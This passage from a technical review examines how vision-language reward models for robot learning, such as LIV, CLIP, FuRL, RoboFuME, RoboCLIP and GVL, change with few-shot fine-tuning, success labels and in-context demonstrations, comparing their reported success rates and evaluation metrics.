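The planning experiments, in which the goal was always a sentence, are a better test. Besides LIV and CLIP, Ma and colleagues tested R3M, whose training includes a small network that scores how far a video has progressed towards what a sentence describes. They also tested LOReL, a classifier that predicts whether the change between two images completes an instruction. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

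| Reward | Franka Kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, untouched | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV, tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| CLIP, untouched | 0 | 18.2 |
| CLIP, tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| CLIP, tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2 | 30.7 |
| R3M, untouched | 8.8 | 18.3 |
| R3M, tuned with R3M's loss | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| LOReL, trained from scratch | 9.6 | 47.9 |
| LOReL, started from R3M's weights | 16.8 | 47.5 |

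Every encoder improved when fine-tuned on in-domain data, and CLIP improved far more with LIV's loss than with its own. The reported spreads are around 3 to 5 points for most of the tuned encoders. The main gains are much larger than that, but some of the differences between the best methods are not.

In the kitchen column, tuning used the 250 demonstrations, which is the upper limit of few-shot adaptation. In the Meta-World column, it used the 50,000 random episodes, recorded on a table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. A program labelled each episode using the simulator's true state, producing 2,311 different descriptions. The rise from 29.7% to 55.2% is therefore evidence about large-scale in-domain training, and we can infer little from it about tuning on a handful of demonstrations.

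In the kitchen, the planner tried each of its 128 action sequences in the simulator itself, so its predictions were perfect. It also began from a fixed sequence of movements that brought the gripper close to the right object. A real robot would have to find the object and would need a learned model of its surroundings, like the video-prediction model used in Meta-World. Even with these advantages, the planner succeeded in only one run in five with the tuned LIV reward.

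The kind of goal may matter as much as the tuning. The VIP experiments used the same planning method in the same simulated kitchen, but gave frozen VIP a goal image instead of a sentence, and it solved about 30% of the tasks. The two results are not directly comparable, since the VIP experiments used 12 tasks and three camera views, but they suggest that much of LIV's gain in the kitchen came from improving how it matched images to language, which isn't necessary when the goal is an image. This fits the similarity curves, in which pretrained LIV already tracked visual progress in the kitchen but not progress towards the goal described in the sentence.

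Ma and colleagues' test with random instructions supports this reading. Success with tuned LIV fell from 20.0% to 0% when a random instruction replaced the correct one, so its reward depended on the instruction. Success with untuned LIV barely changed, from 1.3% to 1.0%, and with untuned R3M it rose from 8.8% to 12.1%. R3M's pretraining gives higher scores to images further apart in time, which usually look more different, so a planner using it favours any action that visibly changes the kitchen. Untuned R3M's 8.8% therefore reflects accidental successes. Tuned R3M reached 16.1% with the correct instruction and 0% with a random one, so the improvement from 8.8% understates the effect of tuning.

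CLIP's loss helped planning without putting earlier images in order because, as Ma and colleagues point out, their planners score only the last image of each action sequence, and CLIP's loss matches last images to sentences. However, when no sequence finishes the task, the planner still has to find the one that came closest, so the order of unfinished states matters. This probably explains why CLIP's loss did so much worse than LIV's in the kitchen, where random movements rarely complete a task.

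The gap between methods also depends on the planner. In Meta-World, Ma and colleagues repeated the test with three rounds of optimisation instead of one. Fine-tuned LIV rose from 55.2% to 57.8%, while LOReL trained from scratch rose from 47.9% to 55.4%, which cut LIV's lead from about 7 points to about 2. CLIP without fine-tuning fell from 18.2% to 14.7%, which suggests that the stronger search found more of its errors. CLIP fine-tuned with LIV's loss fell slightly, from 45.3% to 44.4%.

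### How much of the gain depends on pretraining?

LOReL trained from scratch, without a pretrained encoder, came close to tuned LIV in Meta-World when given 50,000 episodes, so in-domain data alone could provide much of the performance there. With 250 demonstrations, it reached 9.6%, about half of LIV's 20.0%, and starting from R3M's weights raised this to 16.8%. Pretraining mattered more when data were scarce, which is the situation few-shot adaptation is meant for.

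Ma and colleagues report a more extreme case with VIP on a real robot arm. They collected about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks and trained policies by reward-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions, as cloning does, but gives more weight to those followed by a high reward. With the pretrained, frozen VIP encoder, success was 100% for closing a drawer, 90% for pushing a bottle, 60% for placing a melon and 90% for folding a towel. With a VIP encoder trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, success was 0% on all four tasks, and the hardware's safety check stopped the robot in almost every run.

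Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning the encoder fitted its training recordings instead of learning features that carry over to new ones. But the encoder trained from scratch also scored 0% with plain behavior cloning, which doesn't use the reward. Because the encoder failed as an input to the policy, the experiment can't show how good its reward was. They also didn't test the intermediate case, a pretrained VIP encoder fine-tuned on those 20 demonstrations.

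### A better reward can be a worse input for a policy

The same tuning can improve an encoder's reward but make its embeddings less useful as input to a policy. Ma and colleagues froze each tuned encoder and trained behavior-cloning policies on its embeddings. The table gives their success rates in percent, with the kitchen first and Meta-World second.

| Starting encoder | Untouched | LIV's loss | CLIP's loss | VIP's loss alone |
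|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 17.7 / 20.6 | 19.2 / 27.8 | 17.1 / 30.8 | 3.2 / 30.6 |
| CLIP | 22.0 / 19.4 | 26.8 / 33.9 | 14.0 / 16.4 | 14.8 / 30.0 |
| LIV | 29.3 / 30.6 | 32.3 / 35.8 | 15.1 / 21.4 | 17.3 / 20.3 |

Tuning CLIP with its own loss raised planning success in both settings, from 0% to 3.2% and from 18.2% to 30.7%. But it lowered cloning success from 22.0% to 14.0% in the kitchen and from 19.4% to 16.4% in Meta-World. A cloning policy has to choose an action at every image, so it performs worse when the embeddings of intermediate images become disordered or collapse together.

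Fine-tuning with VIP's loss alone didn't solve the problem either, since it lowered cloning performance on the kitchen tasks for all three starting encoders. Ma and colleagues again attribute this to overfitting on the small dataset. Only the sum of the two losses improved cloning in all six cases, perhaps because each loss limits the harm from the other.

Fine-tuning LIV improved planning much more than cloning. In the kitchen, planning success rose by 18.7 points and cloning success by 3.0, with reported spreads in cloning of about 5 points. Cloning results alone would therefore have missed most of the tuning's effect on the reward. Cloning was also a fairly insensitive test in Meta-World, where an untuned encoder with random weights scored 20.6%, slightly above CLIP.

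The real-robot results for tuned LIV are also for cloning. Ma and colleagues report a clear improvement on tasks such as putting an apple in a black pot, though they used more demonstrations than few-shot adaptation allows. They tuned the encoder only on images from the fixed camera and kept the original LIV for the wrist camera, whose view differed too much from the pretraining videos. Tuning changed the scale of the embeddings, so they added a small trainable network to make the two encoders' embeddings compatible. A similarity threshold chosen with the original encoder may likewise not fit the tuned one.

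Policies can gain far more when the encoder is trained with them. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of trials when training also updated the pretrained image encoder, and in 77.2% when the encoder stayed frozen. It reached 78.1% with a randomly initialized encoder trained alongside it, so on this benchmark pretraining brought almost no benefit unless the encoder was also fine-tuned.

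Chen and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained a simple network to predict the robot's actions from their features. It explained 81% of the variation in the actions with the tuned encoder and 24% with the untuned one. Tuning also made the features more clearly ordered from early to late in an episode, which might help a reward. But the experiments are evidence about policies rather than rewards, and the test tasks matched the training demonstrations. The tuning signal came from recorded actions, so it would not prevent a near miss from being embedded closer to the goal than a success. The comparison also used only one training run per encoder.

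### Ten, twenty or fifty demonstrations

The LIV paper includes an experiment with fewer demonstrations, but it again measures cloning performance. Ma and colleagues varied the number of kitchen demonstrations per task, fine-tuned CLIP on them, froze it, and trained a cloning policy on the same demonstrations.

| Demonstrations per task | CLIP, untouched | CLIP, tuned with LIV's loss | CLIP, tuned with time-contrastive and CLIP losses |
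|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3% | 22.0% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 30.7% | 23.3% |
| 50 | 22.0% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

With 10 demonstrations per task, the fine-tuned encoder did as well as CLIP without fine-tuning did with 50. This is useful for someone who wants to clone a policy, but it doesn't show how many demonstrations a reward needs. The experiment didn't use a reward, and the earlier CLIP result showed that cloning success and planning success can move in opposite directions.

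The paper reports these results inconsistently. Its text gives the middle setting as 25 demonstrations, while the table gives 20. The score for 50 demonstrations is 33.0% in this table but 26.8% in the comparison of starting encoders, although both describe CLIP tuned with LIV's loss on the full kitchen data. If the lower figure is right, the gain at 50 demonstrations shrinks from 11 points to about 5, and success no longer rises steadily with more data. The lower figure would also contradict the paper's claim that LIV's loss improves success by more than 40% in every environment, since going from 22.0% to 26.8% is a relative improvement of only 22%.

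Fine-tuning on a small dataset also repeats each demonstration many times. Ma and colleagues list one tuning schedule of 10,000 steps with 64 clips each, or 640,000 draws in total. With the full set of 250 kitchen demonstrations, each is drawn 2,560 times. With 10 demonstrations per task, there are only 50 in total, and the same schedule would draw each one 12,800 times. Each Meta-World episode is drawn about 13 times.

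High counts alone don't imply overfitting, since LIV's pretraining drew each of its clips more than 1,100 times. The variety of the material also matters. A kitchen demonstration has about 1,225 combinations of a starting image and a "now" image, so over 12,800 draws VIP's loss would use each combination about ten times on average. InfoNCE uses only the last image and the sentence, so it would use the same pair 12,800 times. This may partly explain why CLIP's loss did so badly on the small kitchen dataset.

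### Tests of reward quality with few demonstrations

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tuned LIV on 20 Meta-World tasks, using only five demonstrations of each, and then tested the reward itself on 17 other tasks. These looked similar to the training tasks but needed different movements, such as closing a door instead of opening it. On successful demonstrations of the new tasks, the correlation between reward and time was −0.03 before tuning and 0.55 after.

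They also collected videos of failures, near misses and successes from agents at different stages of training, and checked whether the average rewards ranked them correctly. Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, from −0.32 to 0.47. This is stronger evidence than a smooth curve, because the videos include behaviour that no demonstrator would record. Fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations in total can therefore make LIV's reward much better in a simulated scene, even for tasks outside the tuning data.

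Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect on a real two-armed robot. After they tuned LIV on 15 tasks with five demonstrations each, the correlation with time on five new tasks fell from 0.22 to −0.18. The new tasks were deliberately different from the training tasks, so tuning may still have improved the reward on the training tasks. But a user can't assume that the simulated gain will carry over.

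Tuned LIV was also inconsistent when instructions were reworded. Across four phrasings of each Meta-World instruction, its average rank correlation was 0.27, and the variance between phrasings rose from 0.08 before tuning to 0.28 after. Testing only one phrasing could therefore make the tuned model look better or worse than it is.

Zhang and colleagues' own method keeps the image and text encoders frozen, because tuning them sometimes hurt generalisation in early experiments. They trained a small network on top to predict what fraction of the task is complete. With only the 100 demonstrations as training data, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.67 with time and a rank correlation of 0.76 on the failures, near misses and successes, both better than tuned LIV. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the new network also takes a sequence of images as input,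 while LIV takes a single image.

It also learns from artificial failures. During training, a demonstration video plays forward to a random point and then backwards for a while, and the target for predicted progress falls during the reversed part. A video of a robot grasping a cup then looks as if the robot had dropped it. In the full version of the method, which adds about 356,000 recorded episodes from other robots, the rank correlation was 0.82 with the reversed footage and 0.56 without it. Much of the advantage over tuned LIV may therefore come from training on examples of lost progress.

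The most useful test of the in-domain data removed the 100 demonstrations and kept the episodes from other robots. On successful videos of new tasks, the rank correlation between reward and time fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, but the rank correlation across failures, near misses and successes fell from 0.82 to 0.18. Checking only how smoothly the reward rises in successful videos would therefore have missed most of the benefit of the in-domain data.

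Many studies nonetheless rely on this kind of check. *Position* (2026), a paper on why robot reward models need examples of bad behaviour, points out that rank correlation with time on expert videos often misses finer aspects of how a robot carries out a task. Its evaluation instead compares the reward model's ranking of real robot attempts with human rankings.

Newer reward models are mostly tuned versions of generative VLMs. Studies of them test different amounts of data but have not yet produced a simple curve of reward quality against the number of demonstrations. *Grana* (2026) adapts its models with 15 labelled trajectories per task and tests them on 24 to 30 unseen ones. In its comparison of four reward models, those with lower prediction error on 50 held-out tasks led to equal or higher success on two assembly tasks. This suggests that held-out error may be a useful measure of reward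 quality, though four models and two tasks are a small sample.

The choice of which model to fine-tune still matters for these larger models. In *Robometer* (2026), a reward model trained on robot data improved further when fine-tuned on a new dataset. A general-purpose VLM fine-tuned on the same dataset was still worse than the reward model before fine-tuning on two of three measures, including how well it separated successes from failures.

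Experiments in *Event2Reward* (2026) show that current methods use very different amounts and kinds of data. Robo-Dopamine, one of the comparison models, adapts to each LIBERO task with two passes over a single expert demonstration, far fewer than the thousands of draws in LIV's schedule. Event2Reward uses 200 trajectories for each group of ten tasks, or about 20 per task, and many of these are not expert demonstrations. In one group, 114 come from experts, 58 are clumsy successes and 28 are failures. In each of the other three groups, only 75 come from experts.

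## How can a few labels of success and failure correct the reward?

Labels can correct a reward because they can include failures, which demonstrations lack. In the drawer example, the near miss scores higher (0.96) than the true success (0.936). Demonstrations show the drawer almost shut only while the arm is still pushing it. No competent demonstrator withdraws the arm with the drawer ajar, so the near miss never appears in the training data and nothing in the loss lowers its score.

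Large robot datasets have the same gap. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, consists mostly of successes, according to *RoboReward* (2026). *RoboReward* therefore makes failures out of successes by pairing some videos with instructions that the robot did not carry out and cutting others short so that the task is only partly done. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, uses both methods to train a success detector, but warns that a shortened video may still satisfy a simple instruction. Cutting a video short also can't produce the drawer's near miss, because the shortened video only shows states that the demonstrator passed through.

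Some developers still train reward models without examples of failure. *Dream2Reward* (2026) keeps its image encoder frozen, trains a model only on successful robot and human videos, and uses it to score half-second transitions. Such a model might give low scores to movements unlike those in its videos, but it may not detect that a drawer was left ajar, because withdrawing the arm then looks very much like withdrawing it from a shut drawer.

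### Three ways to train on labels

The simplest way to use labels is to train a classifier with binary cross-entropy. A small network on top of a frozen encoder outputs a number f for each image, which converts to a probability of success, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)). With y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure, the loss is

cross-entropy = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

If the classifier gives the near miss a 90% probability of success, the loss for that image is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. The loss falls to about 0.1 when the probability drops to 10%.

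Two recent systems for real robots work this way. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks on a frozen ResNet-10, a small image encoder, and gives a reward of 1 whenever p exceeds 0.85. *LAMP* (2026), which concerns robot hands, uses the same encoder with a threshold of 0.90. An operator marks the success states, and every other state the robot visits counts as a failure. The failures therefore need no separate labeling, and they can include the robot's own near misses. However, LAMP also uses the classifier to count successes in its evaluation, so a false positive would raise both the reward and the measured success rate.

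Ranking with a margin takes pairs of images and requires only that the success score higher than the failure by a set amount, so the reward can still rise gradually as the robot approaches the goal. A thresholded classifier gives no reward until the end, so the agent has to reach its first success by chance. But ranking doesn't fix the level of the scores, so it provides no natural threshold for deciding that the task is done.

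The third option is to put a question to a generative VLM and train it to answer yes or no. If f_yes and f_no are the model's scores for the two words, then

p(yes) = exp(f_yes) / (exp(f_yes) + exp(f_no))

This is the classifier's formula with f = f_yes − f_no, and the training loss is also cross-entropy. The advantage is that the network has already learned from many images and texts. It also takes the task as a sentence, so one model can judge several tasks.

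### The ranking loss in FuRL

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, use ranking to correct an encoder's reward while the agent is learning. Their agents practise Meta-World tasks in which the simulator rewards only success, and they add a small amount of similarity to that task reward:

reward = task reward + 0.05 × similarity

A frozen encoder's reward measures how similar the camera image is to the instruction. Fu and colleagues call these rewards "fuzzy" because they capture roughly what the task is about but get the details wrong. For example, an agent that was supposed to open a door moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle.

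FuRL leaves the weights of its encoder, LIV, unchanged. It adds two projection heads, each with two layers, one for the image embedding and one for the text embedding. The reward is the cosine between the outputs of the two heads, which learn from this loss:

ranking loss = max(0, r(negative) − r(positive) + margin)

Here r is the similarity and the margin is 0.1. For the drawer, the loss is 0.96 − 0.936 + 0.1 = 0.124. Training lowers the near miss's score and raises the success's score until the success leads by 0.1, after which the pair no longer affects training. Ranking the success higher isn't enough, because if it scored 0.95 and the near miss 0.94, the loss would still be 0.09.

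FuRL applies the loss to two kinds of pairs:

- **Success and failure.** The positive is any image from an attempt that succeeded, and the negative is any image from an attempt that failed.
- **Early and late.** Both images come from the same successful attempt, ten steps apart, and the later one is the positive.

The success–failure pairs are rather crude because each label applies to a whole attempt. The first image of a successful attempt counts as a positive even though the robot has barely moved. The loss therefore also pushes the reward for that image above the reward for the final image of a failed attempt that left a drawer slightly open, although the final image shows more progress.

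Neither kind of pair exists until the agent has succeeded once. If the user supplies a goal image, FuRL can start earlier by ranking failures against each other. It measures each image's straight-line distance to the goal image in LIV's frozen embedding, and if two distances differ by more than 0.2, it trains the heads to score the closer image higher. In the drawer example, the start is 0.894 from the goal and the near miss is 0.283 from it, so the heads would learn to score the near miss higher. This helps the agent get close to the goal, but it relies on the frozen embeddings whose errors the labels are meant to correct.

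An agent stuck at a near miss may never succeed, and then the heads never get a positive example. Fu and colleagues therefore train a second agent on the task reward alone. The two agents take turns controlling the robot within an episode, switching after 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and both learn from the combined experience. They stop taking turns once they have collected 2,500 images from successful attempts.

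### How much do the labels add?

Fu and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, with five runs of a million steps each per task. The table shows average success when the goal position stayed fixed within each run.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 37.0% |
| Similarity alone, frozen encoder | 0% |
| Task reward and frozen LIV | 28.0% |
| Task reward, frozen LIV and relay | 54.0% |
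| FuRL without the goal image | 70.0% |
| FuRL with the goal image | 76.0% |

Adding frozen LIV to the task reward made the agents worse because it hindered exploration. The similarity leads the agent to a place where it receives slightly more reward than nearby, and it never discovers the much larger reward for finishing. Success still has a higher reward than a near miss. In these experiments, the task reward is −1 at every step without success and 0 on success, so with the drawer's similarities, the near miss would receive −1 + 0.05 × 0.96 = −0.952 and the success 0.05 × 0.936 = 0.047.

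The relay addresses this problem without correcting the similarity, and it accounts for 26 of the 48 points between frozen LIV and full FuRL. Training the heads on successes and failures adds 16 points, and the goal-image stage adds 6. Each run in this setting ends with a success rate of either 0 or 100%, so one run changes the ten-task average by 2 points. The 22 points from these two stages, which Fu and colleagues call alignment, therefore amount to 11 of the 50 runs, including 3 from the goal-image stage.

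The two parts also depend on each other. Without the relay, agents failed completely at pressing a button and opening a door, because they never produced the successes that the heads need. With the relay but no alignment, they succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, and full FuRL reached 100% on both tasks.

The gains were smaller when the goal position changed between episodes. Average success was 49.8% with the task reward alone, 57.4% with frozen LIV and the relay, and 64.6% with FuRL. Alignment therefore added 7.2 points, while the standard deviations across runs were 5 to 8 points. Much of the difference from the fixed-goal result comes from the task of pushing an object to a target, where FuRL's success fell from 80% to 6%. The agent had learned to shove the object without grasping it, and the arm sometimes hid the object or the target from the camera.

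FuRL also worked with CLIP in place of LIV, raising average success from 38% to 70% with fixed goals. Because this comparison tests the relay and alignment together, it doesn't show how much the labels contributed. When Fu and colleagues removed the pretrained embeddings, the agents did worse than with full FuRL but better than with the task reward alone, so pretraining accounts for only part of the gain.

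Two tasks, inserting a peg and picking up an object to place it elsewhere, stayed at 0% success in every condition. Both require the robot to grasp an object and then move it to the right place. The agents never did this by chance, so there were no successes to align the reward to.

### Where would the labels come from on a real robot?

FuRL's labels come from the simulator's true task reward, which marks every attempt correctly throughout training. A real robot has no such signal, so a person or another model would have to judge the attempts. The experiments therefore show that accurate labels can correct a similarity reward, but they don't show that a few labels are enough. Fu and colleagues trained the heads separately for each task, so a new task would need new labels.

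Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, give some idea of how many judgements this kind of correction can take. Their method tunes CLIP without labels, using regularities of the task. For instance, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left should score the same as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. For comparison, they also tuned CLIP on judgements of which of two attempts was better. Matching the label-free method took about 670 judgements for driving a car up a hill, 5,600 for balancing a pole, 8,800 for turning a cube in a robot hand and 13,500 for reaching with a robot arm.

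These counts don't convert directly into success labels, since a comparison doesn't show whether either attempt succeeded. They may also understate the supervision, because Koussios and colleagues first trained CLIP on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. Still, even the smallest count is far more than a few dozen.

Luo and colleagues later found that FuRL did much worse than their own method on simulated humanoids. They suspect that tuning on successful attempts works poorly there. However, to save computing time, they had changed how often FuRL updated its reward.

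Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, also report better results than FuRL on eight Meta-World tasks. They found that CLIP's embeddings grouped images by camera angle rather than by task, so they tuned the image encoder on only 500 automatically collected in-domain images to separate the scene from the viewpoint. This tuning doesn't depend on which attempts succeeded. But the full method also uses images of intermediate goals, filters out weak scores and keeps the true task reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tuning alone.

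### RoboFuME: yes-or-no answers on a real robot

In *Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy*, Yang, Mark and colleagues (2023) trained a real robot arm without access to the true task reward. Their system, RoboFuME, gets its reward from MiniGPT-4, an early open generative VLM. GPT-4 first turns the name of the task into a question, such as whether the cabbage is in the sink. MiniGPT-4 then answers from the current camera image, and the robot receives a reward if "yes" is more probable than "no".

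Yang and colleagues call the untuned model's performance "unsatisfactory" but give no figures or examples, so we don't know how much tuning improved its accuracy. They tuned it on three kinds of data:

- 50 demonstrations of the task and 50 of undoing it
- fewer than 20 failed attempts, covering both directions
- demonstrations of other tasks from a public robot dataset

The last three images of each demonstration counted as "yes" and all earlier ones as "no", so nobody had to label images one by one. This rule provides some negatives from demonstrations, but only the failed attempts can show the robot stopping short of the goal. It also produces contradictory labels, since the fourth image from the end may look just like the third.

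After tuning, the robot practised on its own for 30,000 steps, or 2 to 4 hours, alternating between doing the task and undoing it. Average performance on five tasks rose from 50% to 76%, compared with 48% for behaviour cloning. The largest gain was for putting a lid on a pot, from 40% to 95%. For one of the five tasks, sweeping candies, the score is the share of candies moved rather than the share of successful trials.

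Yang and colleagues checked the model's answers on three tasks during practice, using hand-written rules to decide the truth.

| Task | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a cube with a cloth | 6.3% | 80.9% | 89.4% | 15.3% |
| Folding a cloth | 1.2% | 59.8% | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| Moving a pot | 6.1% | 81.3% | 86.9% | 24.3% |

The high accuracy is misleading. The figures for covering the cube imply that only about 6% of the images showed a success, so a model that always answered "no" would have been 94% accurate. The tuned model missed most successes. Yang and colleagues argue that these misses do little harm as long as false positives are rare, since agents exploit undeserved rewards. But precision, the share of rewards that were deserved, was only 15% for covering the cube, because unfinished states were much more common than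 finished ones.

The robot's success at covering the cube nevertheless rose from 60% to 80%, probably in part because training also penalised actions that strayed from the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues found that behaviour got worse during practice without this penalty, so the improvement does not show that the reward would be safe to optimise without it.

A simulated test gives some evidence for combining pretraining with labels. When the task was to place a vase in the correct bin, practice with the tuned MiniGPT-4 reward improved the policy. A classifier trained from scratch on the same labels didn't help, and neither did frozen VIP, whose false positives the agent exploited. Yang and colleagues didn't include the untuned MiniGPT-4 in this test, so it doesn't show directly what the labels added.

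### RoboFuME with a fifth of the demonstrations

In *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how much RoboFuME depends on its in-domain data. The paper shares an author with the RoboFuME paper, so the test isn't fully independent. Lee and colleagues first reproduced RoboFuME's results on two cloth tasks, then ran the system on four tasks with the usual data and with a fifth of it. The smaller set had 10 demonstrations in each direction and 4 failures. The table shows success before and after practice, over 20 trials each.

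| Task | Full data: before → after | One fifth: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Covering a cube with a cloth | 55% → 80% | 45% → 50% |
| Sweeping almonds | 45% → 70% | 40% → 55% |
| Putting a spatula on a plate | 25% → 45% | 10% → 30% |
| Stacking cubes | 15% → 25% | 5% → 15% |
| Average | 35% → 55% | 25% → 37.5% |

With less data, the robot started from a worse policy, so the reward can't account for the whole fall in final success. The improvement during practice is a better measure of the reward's effect. It fell from 20 points to 12.5, even though the robot practised for 45,000 steps instead of 30,000. The improvement shrank only for the cloth and the almonds. It stayed the same for the spatula and the cubes, though the extra practice may have hidden some of the harm from having less data.

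Lee and colleagues report that MiniGPT-4's answers became significantly worse with the smaller dataset, again without giving figures. To limit false positives, they asked the question in four wordings and gave a reward only if all four answers were "yes". The results with less data therefore include this safeguard, which the original system didn't have. They also found that RoboFuME relied on clean demonstrations that all perform the task in much the same way, and that removing the in-domain demonstrations entirely was "catastrophic". That last result reflects the policy's need for demonstrations as well as the reward model's.

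Their own method adds a second reward for following a path that GPT-4o, a newer generative VLM, generates without any tuning. Average success was 67.5% with the full data and about 64% with a fifth of it. A rough zero-shot path can therefore offset much of the loss from having few labels, but the method still uses the tuned MiniGPT-4 to detect when the task is finished. In simulation, the path reward alone did worse than the success reward alone or the two combined.

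### Labels for newer models

Yang and colleagues' conclusion about zero-shot use applies to a model from 2023, and newer generative VLMs are much better at recognising success. *TOPReward* (2026) tested untuned Qwen3-VL models on 279 robot attempts, 129 of them failures. It measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.939 and the 32-billion-parameter model 0.965. *Robometer*, which has 4 billion parameters and a part trained specifically to detect success, reached 0.930. The models differ in size and the test set is TOPReward's own, but a user can no longer assume that a generative VLM needs tuning to recognise success.

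In-domain labels can still improve a strong model. Chen tuned a 27-billion-parameter VLM and tested it on 268 attempts by low-cost SO-101 robot arms. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on successes and failures, rose from 88.1% to 95.2%. On the 80 attempts at two tasks absent from the robot's training data, it rose only from 91.3% to 92.5%, so most of the gain came from tasks with their own labels.

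However, this was not few-shot adaptation, because Chen used 52,598 episodes in total, including 1,388 from the same robot setup, or about 230 for each of the six tasks that setup covered. Robometer's developers used 9,440 failures and 1,282 successes to adapt their model to a new dataset. LoRA worked about as well for this as training the whole model. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) says that adapting such reward models to a task takes around 8 hours on a single workstation graphics card.

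## Can a few demonstrations improve the reward without changing the weights?

A few demonstrations can improve a frozen model's reward, but the gain depends on how they are used. A demonstration can serve as the goal, as a worked example in a prompt, or as a test case for choosing a better instruction. Choosing a better instruction has the best evidence from robots trained with the reward, though the chosen instructions can depend on odd details of one scene.

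### One video as the goal

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, replace the goal image with a goal video. Their encoder, S3D, learned from short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with descriptions, and saw no robots in training. The reward works as follows:

1. The agent acts for 128 steps, and the method keeps 32 of the recorded images.
2. S3D turns these images into a single vector, z.
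3. S3D also turns one demonstration video into a vector, e. A sentence can take the demonstration's place.
4. The agent receives z · e at the last step and nothing before it.

Unlike cosine similarity, the product isn't divided by the vectors' lengths, so a longer embedding can get a higher reward than a closer match. If e is (1, 0), an episode at (1, 0) matches it exactly and gets a reward of 1, while an episode at (3, 3) points 45 degrees away and gets 3. When Gumbsch and colleagues reimplemented the method, rewards for successful demonstrations of the same task differed by up to three orders of magnitude.

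Sontakke and colleagues tested video goals in Franka Kitchen, with one demonstration each for moving a kettle, sliding a cabinet open and opening a hinged cabinet. The agents learned all three tasks with no other reward. They also gave the same demonstrations to GAIL and AIRL, two imitation methods that train a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's and reward the agent for being hard to distinguish. Agents trained this way mostly didn't touch the objects, even though both methods received exact positions instead of images. Videos from outside the simulator also worked as goals in Meta-World, including an animated hand pressing a button and a phone recording of a person opening a fridge.

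The paper claims two to three times the performance of these baselines. In the kitchen, performance means a task reward that rises as the object nears its target, so the claim isn't a ratio of success rates. GAIL and AIRL normally need many demonstrations, so they are weak baselines with only one. Sontakke and colleagues also picked the best version of each policy using the true task reward, which a real robot wouldn't have.

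They also checked which parts of the method mattered:

- **Pretraining.** Networks with random weights sometimes preserve enough of an image to be useful. Here the pretrained S3D gave a better reward than the same network with random weights, so the gain doesn't come from comparing videos alone.
- **Single images.** CLIP, comparing the last image with a sentence, gave very poor results. Sontakke and colleagues attribute this to the missing motion, but the test also replaced the demonstration with text and used a model with different training data.
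- **More demonstrations.** One demonstration worked better than two or four.

The formula helps explain the surprising last result. Adding the rewards from two demonstrations gives z · e₁ + z · e₂ = z · (e₁ + e₂), so the agent is rewarded for matching the sum of the two vectors. If one demonstrator reaches for a door handle from the left and another from the right, the sum may not correspond to any movement that opens the door.

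The agent is also rewarded for copying how the demonstrator moved. In the hinged cabinet task, the demonstrator twirled the robot's wrist, and the trained agent twirled it too. The agent missed the handle but opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The copied movement happened to finish the task here, but the reward doesn't measure whether the door opened separately from how the robot moved.

### Worked examples in the prompt

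*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2024) uses a generative VLM instead of an encoder. Its method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate what percentage of a task is complete in each frame of a video. The user can add demonstrations to the prompt, with the correct percentage beside each frame. Using such examples without training is called in-context learning.

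When the frames are in order, the model tends to give steadily rising percentages whatever the video shows. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffle them, so that the model has to estimate each percentage from the frame's content. They keep the first frame in place and label it 0%, because many videos look equally plausible backwards and nothing else would indicate which end was the start. The model still receives all the frames together, along with its own earlier answers. Asking about one frame at a time gave nearly random estimates.

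To measure the result, the method puts the frames back in order and computes the value-order correlation (VOC):

VOC = rank correlation(predicted percentages, true order of the frames)

A VOC of 1 means the percentages rise throughout, and −1 means they fall throughout. Suppose the model gives four frames 10%, 40%, 30% and 90%. The ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × (1 + 1) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Estimates of 1%, 4%, 3% and 9% would also score 0.8, although the model would be rating a finished task as only 9% complete. A high VOC therefore doesn't help in choosing a threshold for success.

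Shuffling still matters for newer models. *ARS* (2026) used a GVL-style prompt with Qwen3.6-27B to select recorded actions for training a policy. The policy succeeded in 34.1% of trials when the prompt showed the frames shuffled and 0% when it showed them in order. Selection with ordered frames kept 3.6% of the data, compared with 14.8% with shuffled frames, so that policy may have had too little to learn from. Ordered frames did better in a separate test of whether the model avoided reporting progress when the instruction didn't match the video.

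The examples helped a lot in Ma and colleagues' own tests, which covered 250 household tasks, such as folding a dress, on a two-armed robot, with two test videos per task. Without examples, the median VOC was 0.12. With one demonstration of the same task in the prompt, it rose to 0.37, and the share of videos with a positive VOC rose from just over 60% to 90%. On 13 tasks with more data, the average VOC kept rising up to five examples, or 150 images.

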